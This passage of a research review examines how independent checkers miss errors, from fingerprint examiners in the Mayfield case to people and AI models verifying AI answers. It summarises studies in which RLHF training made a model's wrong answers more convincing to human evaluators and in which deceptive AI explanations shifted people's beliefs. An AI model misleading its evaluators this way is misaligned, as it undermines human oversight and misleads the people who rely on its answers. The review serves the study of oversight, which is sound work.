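Researchers can estimate the value of a blind check more directly when they know the right answers. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports such an estimate for one error, wrongly deciding that two prints from the same finger came from different people. The retested examiners had made this error in 8.8% of the relevant comparisons.

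The researchers calculated that a second examiner, working independently, would disagree with 81% of these errors and repeat the other 19%. This 19% false acceptance rate for a blind check is higher than the 8.8% expected if every comparison were equally difficult, so some pairs of prints probably mislead several people. Differences in skill also help the check, because a minority of examiners made a disproportionate share of the errors, and a colleague chosen at random was therefore likely to be more accurate than the person who had made the mistake.

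Much of the benefit of a second check may come from looking again. When the same examiners repeated the comparisons months later, they avoided 69.9% of their earlier errors. A different person would therefore catch only somewhat more errors than the same person after a long break.

The study did not include a non-blind check, so it cannot show how many errors a verifier would miss because they knew the first conclusion. These figures also concern missed matches. A second check may have a different effect on false matches, which can send an innocent person to prison.

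### The misidentification of Brandon Mayfield

The best-known failure of fingerprint verification followed the train bombings in Madrid on 11 March 2004. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes the case. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag and sent images of it to the FBI, which identified it on 19 March as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield was released the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI later apologised.

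Three experienced FBI examiners had agreed on the false match. Kenneth Moses, an outside expert whom Mayfield's own lawyers selected and the court appointed, also agreed. Moses later said he had found eight corresponding features, more than he had ever seen in prints from two different people. At that point, he explained, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

An international panel of fingerprint experts said that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the two later FBI examinations. In its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the Inspector General's office did not find enough evidence that this had caused the error, but thought such knowledge could cause errors in future. The evidence was limited partly because the official verifier declined to be interviewed and FBI policy had not required him to record his reasons.

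The Inspector General put more weight on two other causes, one of which was that the prints were unusually similar. The first examiner had charted 15 features that the crime-scene print seemed to share with Mayfield's, and FBI examiners later used ten of those features to identify Daoud.

The other cause was backward reasoning from Mayfield's print. The examiner apparently saw the remaining five features in the blurred crime-scene print because he had first seen them in Mayfield's clear one. They did not exist on Daoud's finger, and the crime-scene print alone gave little or no support for them. None was among the seven features he had marked before he saw Mayfield's print.

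A blind verifier might have made the same mistake, because Mayfield's print would have looked just as similar without the first examiner's conclusion. The FBI's search method made this problem worse. Its computer searched a database of more than 47 million people for the closest matches, so if the right person was not in the database, the search would still return other people with the most similar prints. One member of the expert panel had come across 25 to 30 false identifications during 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had involved a computer search.

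The Spanish police knew the FBI's conclusion and still disagreed with it. The FBI prepared a chart of the 15 features for them, but they reported on 13 April that the prints did not match. This second check found the mistake more than three weeks before the arrest, but the FBI did not re-examine the print in response. The Inspector General lists that failure among the main causes of the error.

According to the Inspector General's review, the FBI Laboratory later announced that it would introduce blind verification with decoys, which are pairs of prints that do not match. Without decoys, nearly every case that reaches a verifier would be a proposed match, so the verifier could guess the first examiner's conclusion even if nobody revealed it.

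### Recording the evidence first

The five false features in the Mayfield case came from seeing the suspect's print too early. *Linear sequential unmasking* is a procedure for preventing this. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) describes its basic form, which works as follows for fingerprints.

1. The examiner receives the print from the crime scene, without any print from a suspect.
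2. The examiner records the features that are visible in it.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print, called the reference print, and compare the two.
4. If the comparison changes the examiner's view of the crime-scene print, the examiner documents each change.

A more elaborate version also controls when the examiner receives other information about the case, depending on how objective and relevant it is.

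The procedure's main advantage is that it leaves a record of what the examiner saw in the evidence alone. In the Mayfield case, a reviewer with such a record could have asked why the examiner identified five of the 15 features only after seeing Mayfield's print. The examiner still has to see the reference print eventually to make the comparison, and can revise the initial analysis afterward, because the revision may be correct.

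Part of the case for controlling information comes from experiments in which irrelevant facts changed examiners' judgements. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, since examiners also change their minds without new information. In another experiment, researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint database searches. Examiners spent more time on the print at the top of the list and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one.

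Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment had more mixed results. They asked 149 people online to compare a photo of a robber with photos of three other people, each given a random "confidence score" that supposedly came from facial recognition software. Participants rated the face with the highest score as more similar to the robber than the face with the lowest score (4.2 versus 3.2 on a seven-point scale), but they were about equally likely to pick each of the three as the culprit. In a second task, random background information seemed to affect their choices, and they most often picked the person with a supposed record of similar crimes. The participants were not professionals, and only 21 met the researchers' standard on an attention check, so the results may not apply to trained examiners.

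Hiding an earlier conclusion also has a drawback when that conclusion is right. Curley and colleagues showed 195 people short clips of someone walking down a corridor, each followed by a photo of a face. Before some of the photos, participants read a statement, supposedly from a person with exceptional face recognition skills, about whether the face matched. When they read a correct statement that the face matched, participants were more accurate, more confident and faster. A blind verifier works independently but loses this help, and spends time repeating work that the first examiner has usually done correctly.

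### Medicine, auditing and code review

Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Nearly all of the required double checks were "primed", meaning that the first nurse had already given the second information such as the calculated dose. Where the rules required a double check, primed checks were not associated with fewer errors than a check by one nurse. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked doses that did not require it. Fully independent checks might have worked better, but they were too rare to assess.

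Auditors often judge how serious a weakness in a company's financial controls is after the company's managers have already rated it. Earley, Hoffman and Joe found in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (2008) that knowing management's rating pulled auditors' own ratings towards it. Managers have an interest in calling a problem minor, so their influence is more worrying than a neutral colleague's would be. But severity is a matter of judgement, so a change in the ratings doesn't by itself show which ones were correct.

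Software developers reviewing a change to a program can usually see one another's comments. Spadini and colleagues tested whether this narrows their attention in *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), an experiment with 85 developers. Some saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out a bug. When the comment was about a type of bug that reviewers don't normally look for, developers who saw it were more likely to find another bug of the same type and no less likely to find bugs of other types. A comment like this gives the verifier something extra to check, whereas a conclusion that everything is correct may suggest there is nothing left to find.

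## Experiments with people checking AI answers

Unlike most professionals who check a colleague's work, people who check an AI model's answers often know less about the subject than the model, and they may know that it is usually right. They might then accept a wrong answer because the argument for it persuaded them or because they trust the model.

### Training a model on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training a model to win people's approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. It compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks.

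The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, so hardly anyone could have finished one in that time.

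The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the APPS tests for that problem (34 on average). Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. For QuALITY, the researchers ran the training twice. One run used a reward model trained on people's ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For APPS, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

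| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False acceptance rate, before and after (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three runs. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases don't come from a change in which questions it failed.

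Evaluators do not seem to have become more lenient in general, whereas the AI judges did when Cai and colleagues showed them explanations. Approvals and wrong verdicts both include every wrong answer that evaluators accepted, so subtracting one total from the other cancels those answers and leaves only the verdicts on correct ones. If the models' accuracy stayed the same, the rate at which evaluators accepted correct answers hardly changed for programs, rose by about two points with the general reward, and fell by about ten with the task-specific reward. So the training made wrong answers more convincing but did little to make correct ones more convincing.

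The evaluators probably didn't miss errors out of carelessness. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY questions before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves, for example by defending answer A and then switching to B. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The model's programs became harder to read, so the students checking them relied more on testing. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. But it passed every test the student wrote, while the untrained model's program often failed the first one. As with Wason's number rule, the tests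 could reveal errors only in the cases the students thought to try.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and concluded that much of the result may come from major bugs in the training setup. In the QuALITY runs, the reward model was never given the passage, so it couldn't reward arguments for being faithful to the text. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage, and for almost nine in ten questions that wasn't enough to determine the answer. It could therefore still learn to sound right, with little chance of learning to be right more often.

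Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to more than 70%, and they no longer saw the original pattern of the reward rising without accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the pattern did not return. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the pattern, which may also depend on the choice of model or prompt.

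The original researchers replied that they deliberately hid the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters who have no time to check a long article. They said that cutting off long texts is common in this kind of training.

The re-examination included no new human evaluators, and it did not repeat the training that used the task-specific reward or the training on programs. The APPS training had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues doubted that this explained most of the effect there.

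The measurements of the evaluators are still valid, because the faults were in the training and the evaluators did have the passages. They accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. The experiment shows what can happen when training rewards a solver for looking right and gives it little opportunity to improve its accuracy, but it is weak evidence that well-run RLHF has the same effect. In a further test by Wen and colleagues, training that rewarded only correct answers raised the false acceptance rate much less.

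### Checking a model that is usually right

About half of the QuALITY answers that evaluators checked in that study were wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people know the model is right most of the time. An extended version from 2025 gives more detail.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People's first guesses were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. GPT-3.5 was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly.

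People who only chatted with the model got 69% right, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. Those who first read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model's own score or from the score of the group without arguments.

The arguments did make people less inclined to follow the model. After the conversation, the odds people gave to the model's original answer had risen about fivefold in the group without arguments and about threefold in the group with them. On questions the model had got wrong, the group with arguments was clearly more accurate, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The group with arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall. Extra doubt is usually misplaced when a model is right three times out of four.

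In 72 cases, someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from separate pieces of information, or did both. In another 20, the model itself argued for the right answer during the chat. Catching contradictions will probably help less with better models, because a stronger model can be wrong and still consistent.

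The main study gave people more time and better sources. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, they went through these steps:

1. They gave a probability for each of the two answers.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also read six AI-written questions to research.
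3. They gave new probabilities.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI.
5. They gave their final probabilities.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The people who checked its answers were right on 74% without suggested research questions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they had some sense of which answers were doubtful.

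The participants' notes suggest how research could reinforce a mistake. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One who had accepted a wrong answer about hearsay wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." This resembles the positive test strategy, because looking up each rule an answer cites will not reveal a rule it omits.

Most of the suggested research questions did not direct people to the missing rule. Experts judged that only 39% of those written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 wrote the questions as well as the answers, so it may have overlooked the same things in both. The last 39 participants were paid $15 for almost every question they got right, but they too became more confident in wrong answers.

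Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They got 73% of the questions right on average, the same as the people who had GPT-4's help, but their scores varied far more. Two of the ten scored about 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%, and most people who saw its answers scored close to that. Seeing the answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

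That would be direct evidence of the problem, because it would mean some people missed errors they would have avoided alone. But ten people are too few to establish it, and the researchers did not assign them at random. The overall averages also do not show how the ten did on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

### Doing better than the model without judging its reasoning

In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with a language model did better on difficult questions than the model alone or people without it. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

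Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation for the results on one of the two tasks, a test of factual knowledge called MMLU. People may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

A person working with a model can score higher than either would alone, without judging any of the model's arguments. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 two-choice questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30 and guesses the rest, which gives a score of about 65. If the person answers those 30 and copies the model on the other 70, and the model is right on 70% of those, together they score 30 + 49 = 79.

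This strategy helps less as models improve. If the model were right 98% of the time, the same person would raise the score by only 0.6 points, to 98.6. The person would still miss every mistake the model made on questions that the person could not answer.

In the transcripts, people who reached the right answer on MMLU had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. A later replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that people did best when they already knew the answer or quickly accepted the model's. But harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that long conversations made people do worse.

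This explanation does not apply to the other task, which used QuALITY. People had five minutes and could not read the whole story, so they seldom knew the answer already. The number of messages made no detectable difference. Asking the model about the text may have helped them on this task.

### Whether explanations help or mislead

People in all of these experiments saw or could ask for the model's reasoning, and other researchers have tested how such reasoning affects people's checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. People relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

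*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compares AI verdicts given with and without explanations. In the experiment, 589 people each rated 20 statements as true or false on a five-point scale, received feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. Some people saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw a reason for it. About half the feedback was deceptive, calling a true headline false or a false one true. For a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza", for example, the deceptive explanation gave supporting details about a nationwide bus tour.

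Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than deceptive verdicts without explanations did, and they were more persuasive than honest explanations. Trusting AI less, or doing better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind, did not reliably protect people. But explanations were less convincing when the verdict did not follow logically from the reasons, so people were paying some attention to the argument.

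(An earlier report of this research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), also used trivia questions. One printed example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact orange. The authors had each checked the explanations independently.)

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the experiment closest to checking a worked solution. It used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but could rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and received a small bonus for every correct verdict.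 The participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material alongside the answers.

| Material shown with the answer | Correct acceptance rate (%) | False acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 |

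Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments both make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. Their data support this only for one-sided arguments. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers but no more wrong ones, so the reasoning seems to have contained some useful information, even for people who could not have solved the problem themselves.

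Arguments for and against the answer produced the lowest false acceptance rate. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, arguments for both sides also helped when the model was wrong. But each false acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

People's ratings of whether the reasoning had helped them were a poor guide to their accuracy. When they called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of answers, and 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their verdicts were correct. They gave these ratings after deciding, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

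Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when it gives its usual kind of explanation.

Explanations can help when people have something to compare them with. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checked an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. They reported using the explanations in 55.5% of cases where the system was right and 48.1% of cases where it was wrong. Some found mistakes by comparing the explanations with the evidence, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

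Making people explain their own decisions may also help. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) had students write a reason for accepting an AI model's suggestions about their writing. Four of the eight suggestions had a deliberate flaw. The students became more selective but still accepted as many of the sound suggestions as before. Writing a reason also takes time, though, and being asked for one may hint that something is wrong, so the study can't show whether the explanation, the extra time or the hint made the difference.

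Evidence about experts is scarce. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested an AI scheduling tool with people who knew nurse scheduling. They looked at its explanations and liked them, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted its recommendations or how confident they were. The researchers thought the explanations had reassured people without making them examine the advice.

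### Separating trust in the model from the pull of its reasoning

Suppose someone accepts a model's wrong answer to a contract law question. If they accepted it because they believe the model is usually right, hiding its reasoning will not help, and they may need better information about when it fails. If the reasoning persuaded them, hiding it could help even if their trust in the model stays the same.

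Recchia and colleagues' main study cannot separate these causes. Everyone who saw GPT-4's answer also saw its reasoning and knew that the model was usually right. The ten people who worked alone had none of this, so any difference between them and the others could come from the answer, the reasoning or the model's reputation.

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, so trust in a particular version cannot explain why they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The difference must come from the answers and arguments, which is good evidence that the content of a solution matters. But the evaluators saw different solutions before and after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed the same errors without the arguments.

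Danry and colleagues and Palod and colleagues used a more informative comparison, showing some people a bare answer and others the same answer with an explanation. Trust in the AI system can influence both groups, but only the second can be persuaded by the reasoning. The comparison is still imperfect because a fluent explanation can make the system itself seem more competent. However, illogical explanations were less persuasive, which suggests that perceived competence did not account for the whole effect.

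Another approach is to keep the reasoning the same and change its supposed author, as Inglis and Mejia-Ramos did with famous mathematicians. None of these AI experiments did so. A fuller experiment would vary both the reasoning and the source. Some people would see an answer with reasoning and others only the answer, and half of each group would be told that the source is reliable and the other half that it is unreliable. The experiment would also need a group that solved the same problems alone, because most participants in these studies could not have answered the questions without help. When they accepted a wrong answer, they would often have answered wrongly on their own too.

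## Experiments with AI models checking AI solutions

Comparing a verifier's performance with and without a solution in view is much easier with AI models than with people, because a model carries no memory from one run to the next. A researcher can run a model on a problem alone, then on the same problem with a wrong solution attached, and repeat both many times. Some of the experiments below do something close to this. Others change only which model solves and which one checks, and they show more about how often verifiers miss errors than about why.

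### Why strong solvers' errors get through

As described earlier, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught a far smaller share of a strong solver's errors than of a weak solver's. Zhou and colleagues saw the same trend in nearly all of the 15 verifiers they tested, across mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The share of correct solutions that verifiers accepted varied much less with solver strength. It was mostly above 70% even for weak solvers and approached 100% for strong ones.

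Checking helps weaker solvers more than stronger ones. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered out the solutions it judged wrong, the lead shrank to 2.5 points.

The case studies above suggested that a strong solver reasons consistently from an early mistake, with few visible slips. To test this on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors. These were self-contradictions, slips in basic arithmetic or well-known facts, and solutions that never reached an answer. GPT-4.1-mini found fewer surface errors in the wrong solutions of stronger solvers.

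This evidence supports the claim that visible slips become rarer, but it doesn't show that verifiers caught the weak solvers' errors because of those slips. Testing that would require comparing wrong solutions by the same solver, with and without slips, to see which ones the verifiers caught. Using an AI model to count the slips is also somewhat circular, since it may overlook them in the same fluent solutions that fool other verifiers.

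Verifiers also reject correct solutions, and the cause of this error is clearer. The models often worked out their own answer and compared it with the candidate's. If their own answer was wrong, they rejected a correct solution for disagreeing with it. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis of GPT-4o's verdicts, 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems contained a mistake of this kind. Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions on easier problems.

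For ordinary models, the rate of false acceptances showed no consistent relationship with problem difficulty, but two models that reason at length before answering made fewer false acceptances on easier problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve almost all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their verification scores still differed by about 0.1 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. So a model that can solve a problem may still miss a mistake in someone else's solution.

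### Are the errors simply harder to see?

Different solvers make different errors, so the design can't establish that strong solvers' reasoning is what misleads verifiers.

Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. This keeps the problems the same, but the errors can still differ. Suppose the weak solver fails a problem 50 times out of 64 and the strong solver fails it twice. The weak solver's failures will include misreadings, bad arithmetic and unfinished attempts. The strong solver avoids those, and its two failures may both come from a subtle trap in the problem. A verifier solving the problem alone might make the same mistake, and would then accept the strong solver's answer because it matched its own, regardless of how the solution was written.

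Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. If the reference answer is wrong, a strong solver is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong, and a verifier that accepts this answer counts as fooled. Such problems are especially likely to survive the filter, because nearly every solver is marked wrong on them. The researchers rechecked for answers that matched the key in a different form, but this check cannot detect errors in the key.

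A better test would put the same wrong step in two solutions, one coherent and one clumsy, or record how each verifier answers when it is given no solution.

### Checking Olympiad proofs

Having experts read every line avoids the problem of the answer key. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, mostly proofs, from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

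The researchers then asked 29 AI systems to judge the same steps. The table gives results for seven of them. A verifier accepts a solution if it marks every step as correct. The last column comes from a separate request to name the first wrong step.

| Verifier | Correct acceptance rate (%) | False acceptance rate (%) | Flawed solutions where it named the first wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 6.3 | 62.7 |
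| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 9.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.1 | 20.3 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6 | 41.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.5 | 68.4 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6 | 79.7 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6 | 83.5 | 1.3 |

The weaker verifiers approved almost every solution. GPT-5 did far better, rejecting 94% of the flawed solutions, but it located the first error in only 63% of them, so it may have rejected some for the wrong reason.

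GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked one another's solutions, and all three found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Claude was also the weakest solver, with four fully correct solutions out of 72, which fits the results on solver strength. But GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, even though Gemini had produced fewer fully correct solutions than GPT-5.

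Two of the accepted errors look very much like framing. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but had shown it for only one input. The verifier, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, approved the step without mentioning the leap. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a number into a whole part and a fraction, then dealt only with odd whole parts and large fractions, so its argument didn't cover numbers like 2.1. Seed-OSS-36B approved that step too. In both cases the verifier seems to have checked the written argument without looking for what was missing. It may also have filled the gap silently, a habit that a later section discusses. The examples are only suggestive, because nobody reports whether Seed-OSS-36B would have covered the missing case in its own proof.

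Pandit and colleagues also tried giving verifiers more computing time. Letting the small model gpt-oss-20B reason for longer improved its checking considerably, but taking a majority vote over as many as 16 of its quick verdicts hardly helped. Voting would fix most misses if the verifier usually caught an error and only occasionally overlooked it. So many of the missed errors were probably ones that the model catches less than half the time when it checks quickly.

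### Verifiers that resemble the solver

If verifiers tend to share a solver's mistakes, choosing a verifier that works differently from the solver should help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) covered 37 models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to science questions. It compared how models checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from a different family.

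Their main measure is *verifier gain*, the accuracy of accepted solutions when a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts one, minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. If a solver is right half the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones, then 75% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 25 points. If the verifier instead accepts 80% of the wrong ones, only about 53% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of about 3 points.

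Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Additional training in reasoning made the Qwen models much better at solving problems but also made them accept more of their own errors.

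Asking a model to check its own solution may help little, partly because some models already check their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". They found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of solutions by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. An error that remains after this checking is likely to be one the model can't detect.

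Model family is a crude measure of similarity, so the researchers also compared the content of two models' solutions, using numerical representations of the text. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the solver's. The same was true of 24 pairs within families.

One explanation is that models favour reasoning that looks like their own. Another is that similar models make the same mistakes, so the verifier reaches the same wrong answer and finds no error. Similarly, in the fingerprint study described earlier, a second examiner was more likely to repeat an error than overall error rates would predict. The study by Lu and colleagues doesn't show which explanation is right. They write that each verifier received "the problem and solver answer". If that means only the final answer, the solver's argument can't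 have swayed the verifiers.

Checking also brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions about facts. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to test against the rules, however the solver arrived at it, but checking a claim about biology takes much the same knowledge as making it. Using a verifier from a different model family therefore helps more on some tasks than others, because two models that lack the same fact will both miss the error, even if they reason differently.

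### Reading a wrong draft

The experiments so far compare different solvers and verifiers, but in *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared each model with itself. Eleven models tried to solve problems alone, then tried again after reading a wrong draft by an AI model. The researchers told them to check the draft step by step, say whether it was correct, and then give their own solution, reusing the draft if it was right.

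The researchers chose problems that a group of good open-weight models (models anyone can download) sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and they took the wrong drafts from the same group. On ten problems from AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, GPT-OSS-20B was right 51.9% of the time alone and 17.5% after reading one wrong draft. Ten problems is a very small sample, but the model's accuracy also fell on 653 arithmetic puzzles, from 78.3% to 41.6%.

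This is the most direct evidence so far that a verifier can miss errors it would have avoided alone. Both conditions use the same model, problems and answer key, so the objections to the solver-strength experiments don't apply. On the AIME problems, the verifier also performed worse than the models whose drafts it checked.

GPT-5's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems fell only from 88.8% to 88.1% when it was shown wrong drafts, but it lost about six points on small sets from two 2025 competitions. Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing on two of the four competition sets and three to four points on the others. These were the newest models in the experiment, and their developers have since released stronger ones, which may resist wrong drafts better still. The drafts came from models weaker than GPT-5, so its results don't show how well it would resist wrong drafts from a stronger solver.

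Relying on a draft is generally reasonable, since correct drafts usually raised accuracy a great deal and the models had no advance information that this one was wrong. Part of the drop in accuracy must come from models that accepted the draft and repeated its answer. To look for other causes, Cheng and colleagues examined two situations. In one, the instructions said repeatedly that the draft was wrong and warned the model not to copy its answer. In the other, the researchers kept only the runs in which the model had itself labeled the draft incorrect. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the ten AIME 2024 problems.

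| Model | Alone | After a wrong draft | After a draft labelled wrong | After calling the draft wrong itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |

A label should help, if anything, because it rules out one answer. Yet all four models did worse with a labelled draft than with no draft at all, and GPT-OSS-120B did even worse than when the draft had no label. Questions from the general knowledge test MMLU were an exception, since labelled drafts raised most models' scores above what they achieved alone. With four options to choose from, crossing one out is a real advantage. (But GPQA, a harder science test, is also multiple choice, and there all six models with labelled drafts still did worse than alone.)

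The results in the last column are more mixed. Nemotron-32B did better after finding the draft's mistake than it did alone, whereas GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its solo score. The column also overstates the models' performance, because the runs in which a model correctly spots the error are likely to be among its better ones. GPT-OSS-20B's poor result is therefore harder to dismiss, since the draft still misled it after it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

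This last kind of failure may not matter to someone who needs only a verdict, because the verifier still correctly rejects the draft. It matters when the verifier must also supply a correction, or when a model revises its own work. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly read and revise its previous attempt, and its accuracy declined from round to round. Accuracy rose when the model instead solved the problem from scratch several times and took the most common answer.

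### How the draft shapes the next attempt

A model that has rejected a draft might still repeat the draft's approach. This is hard to measure in ordinary mathematics but easy in the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four whole numbers, using each number once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing.

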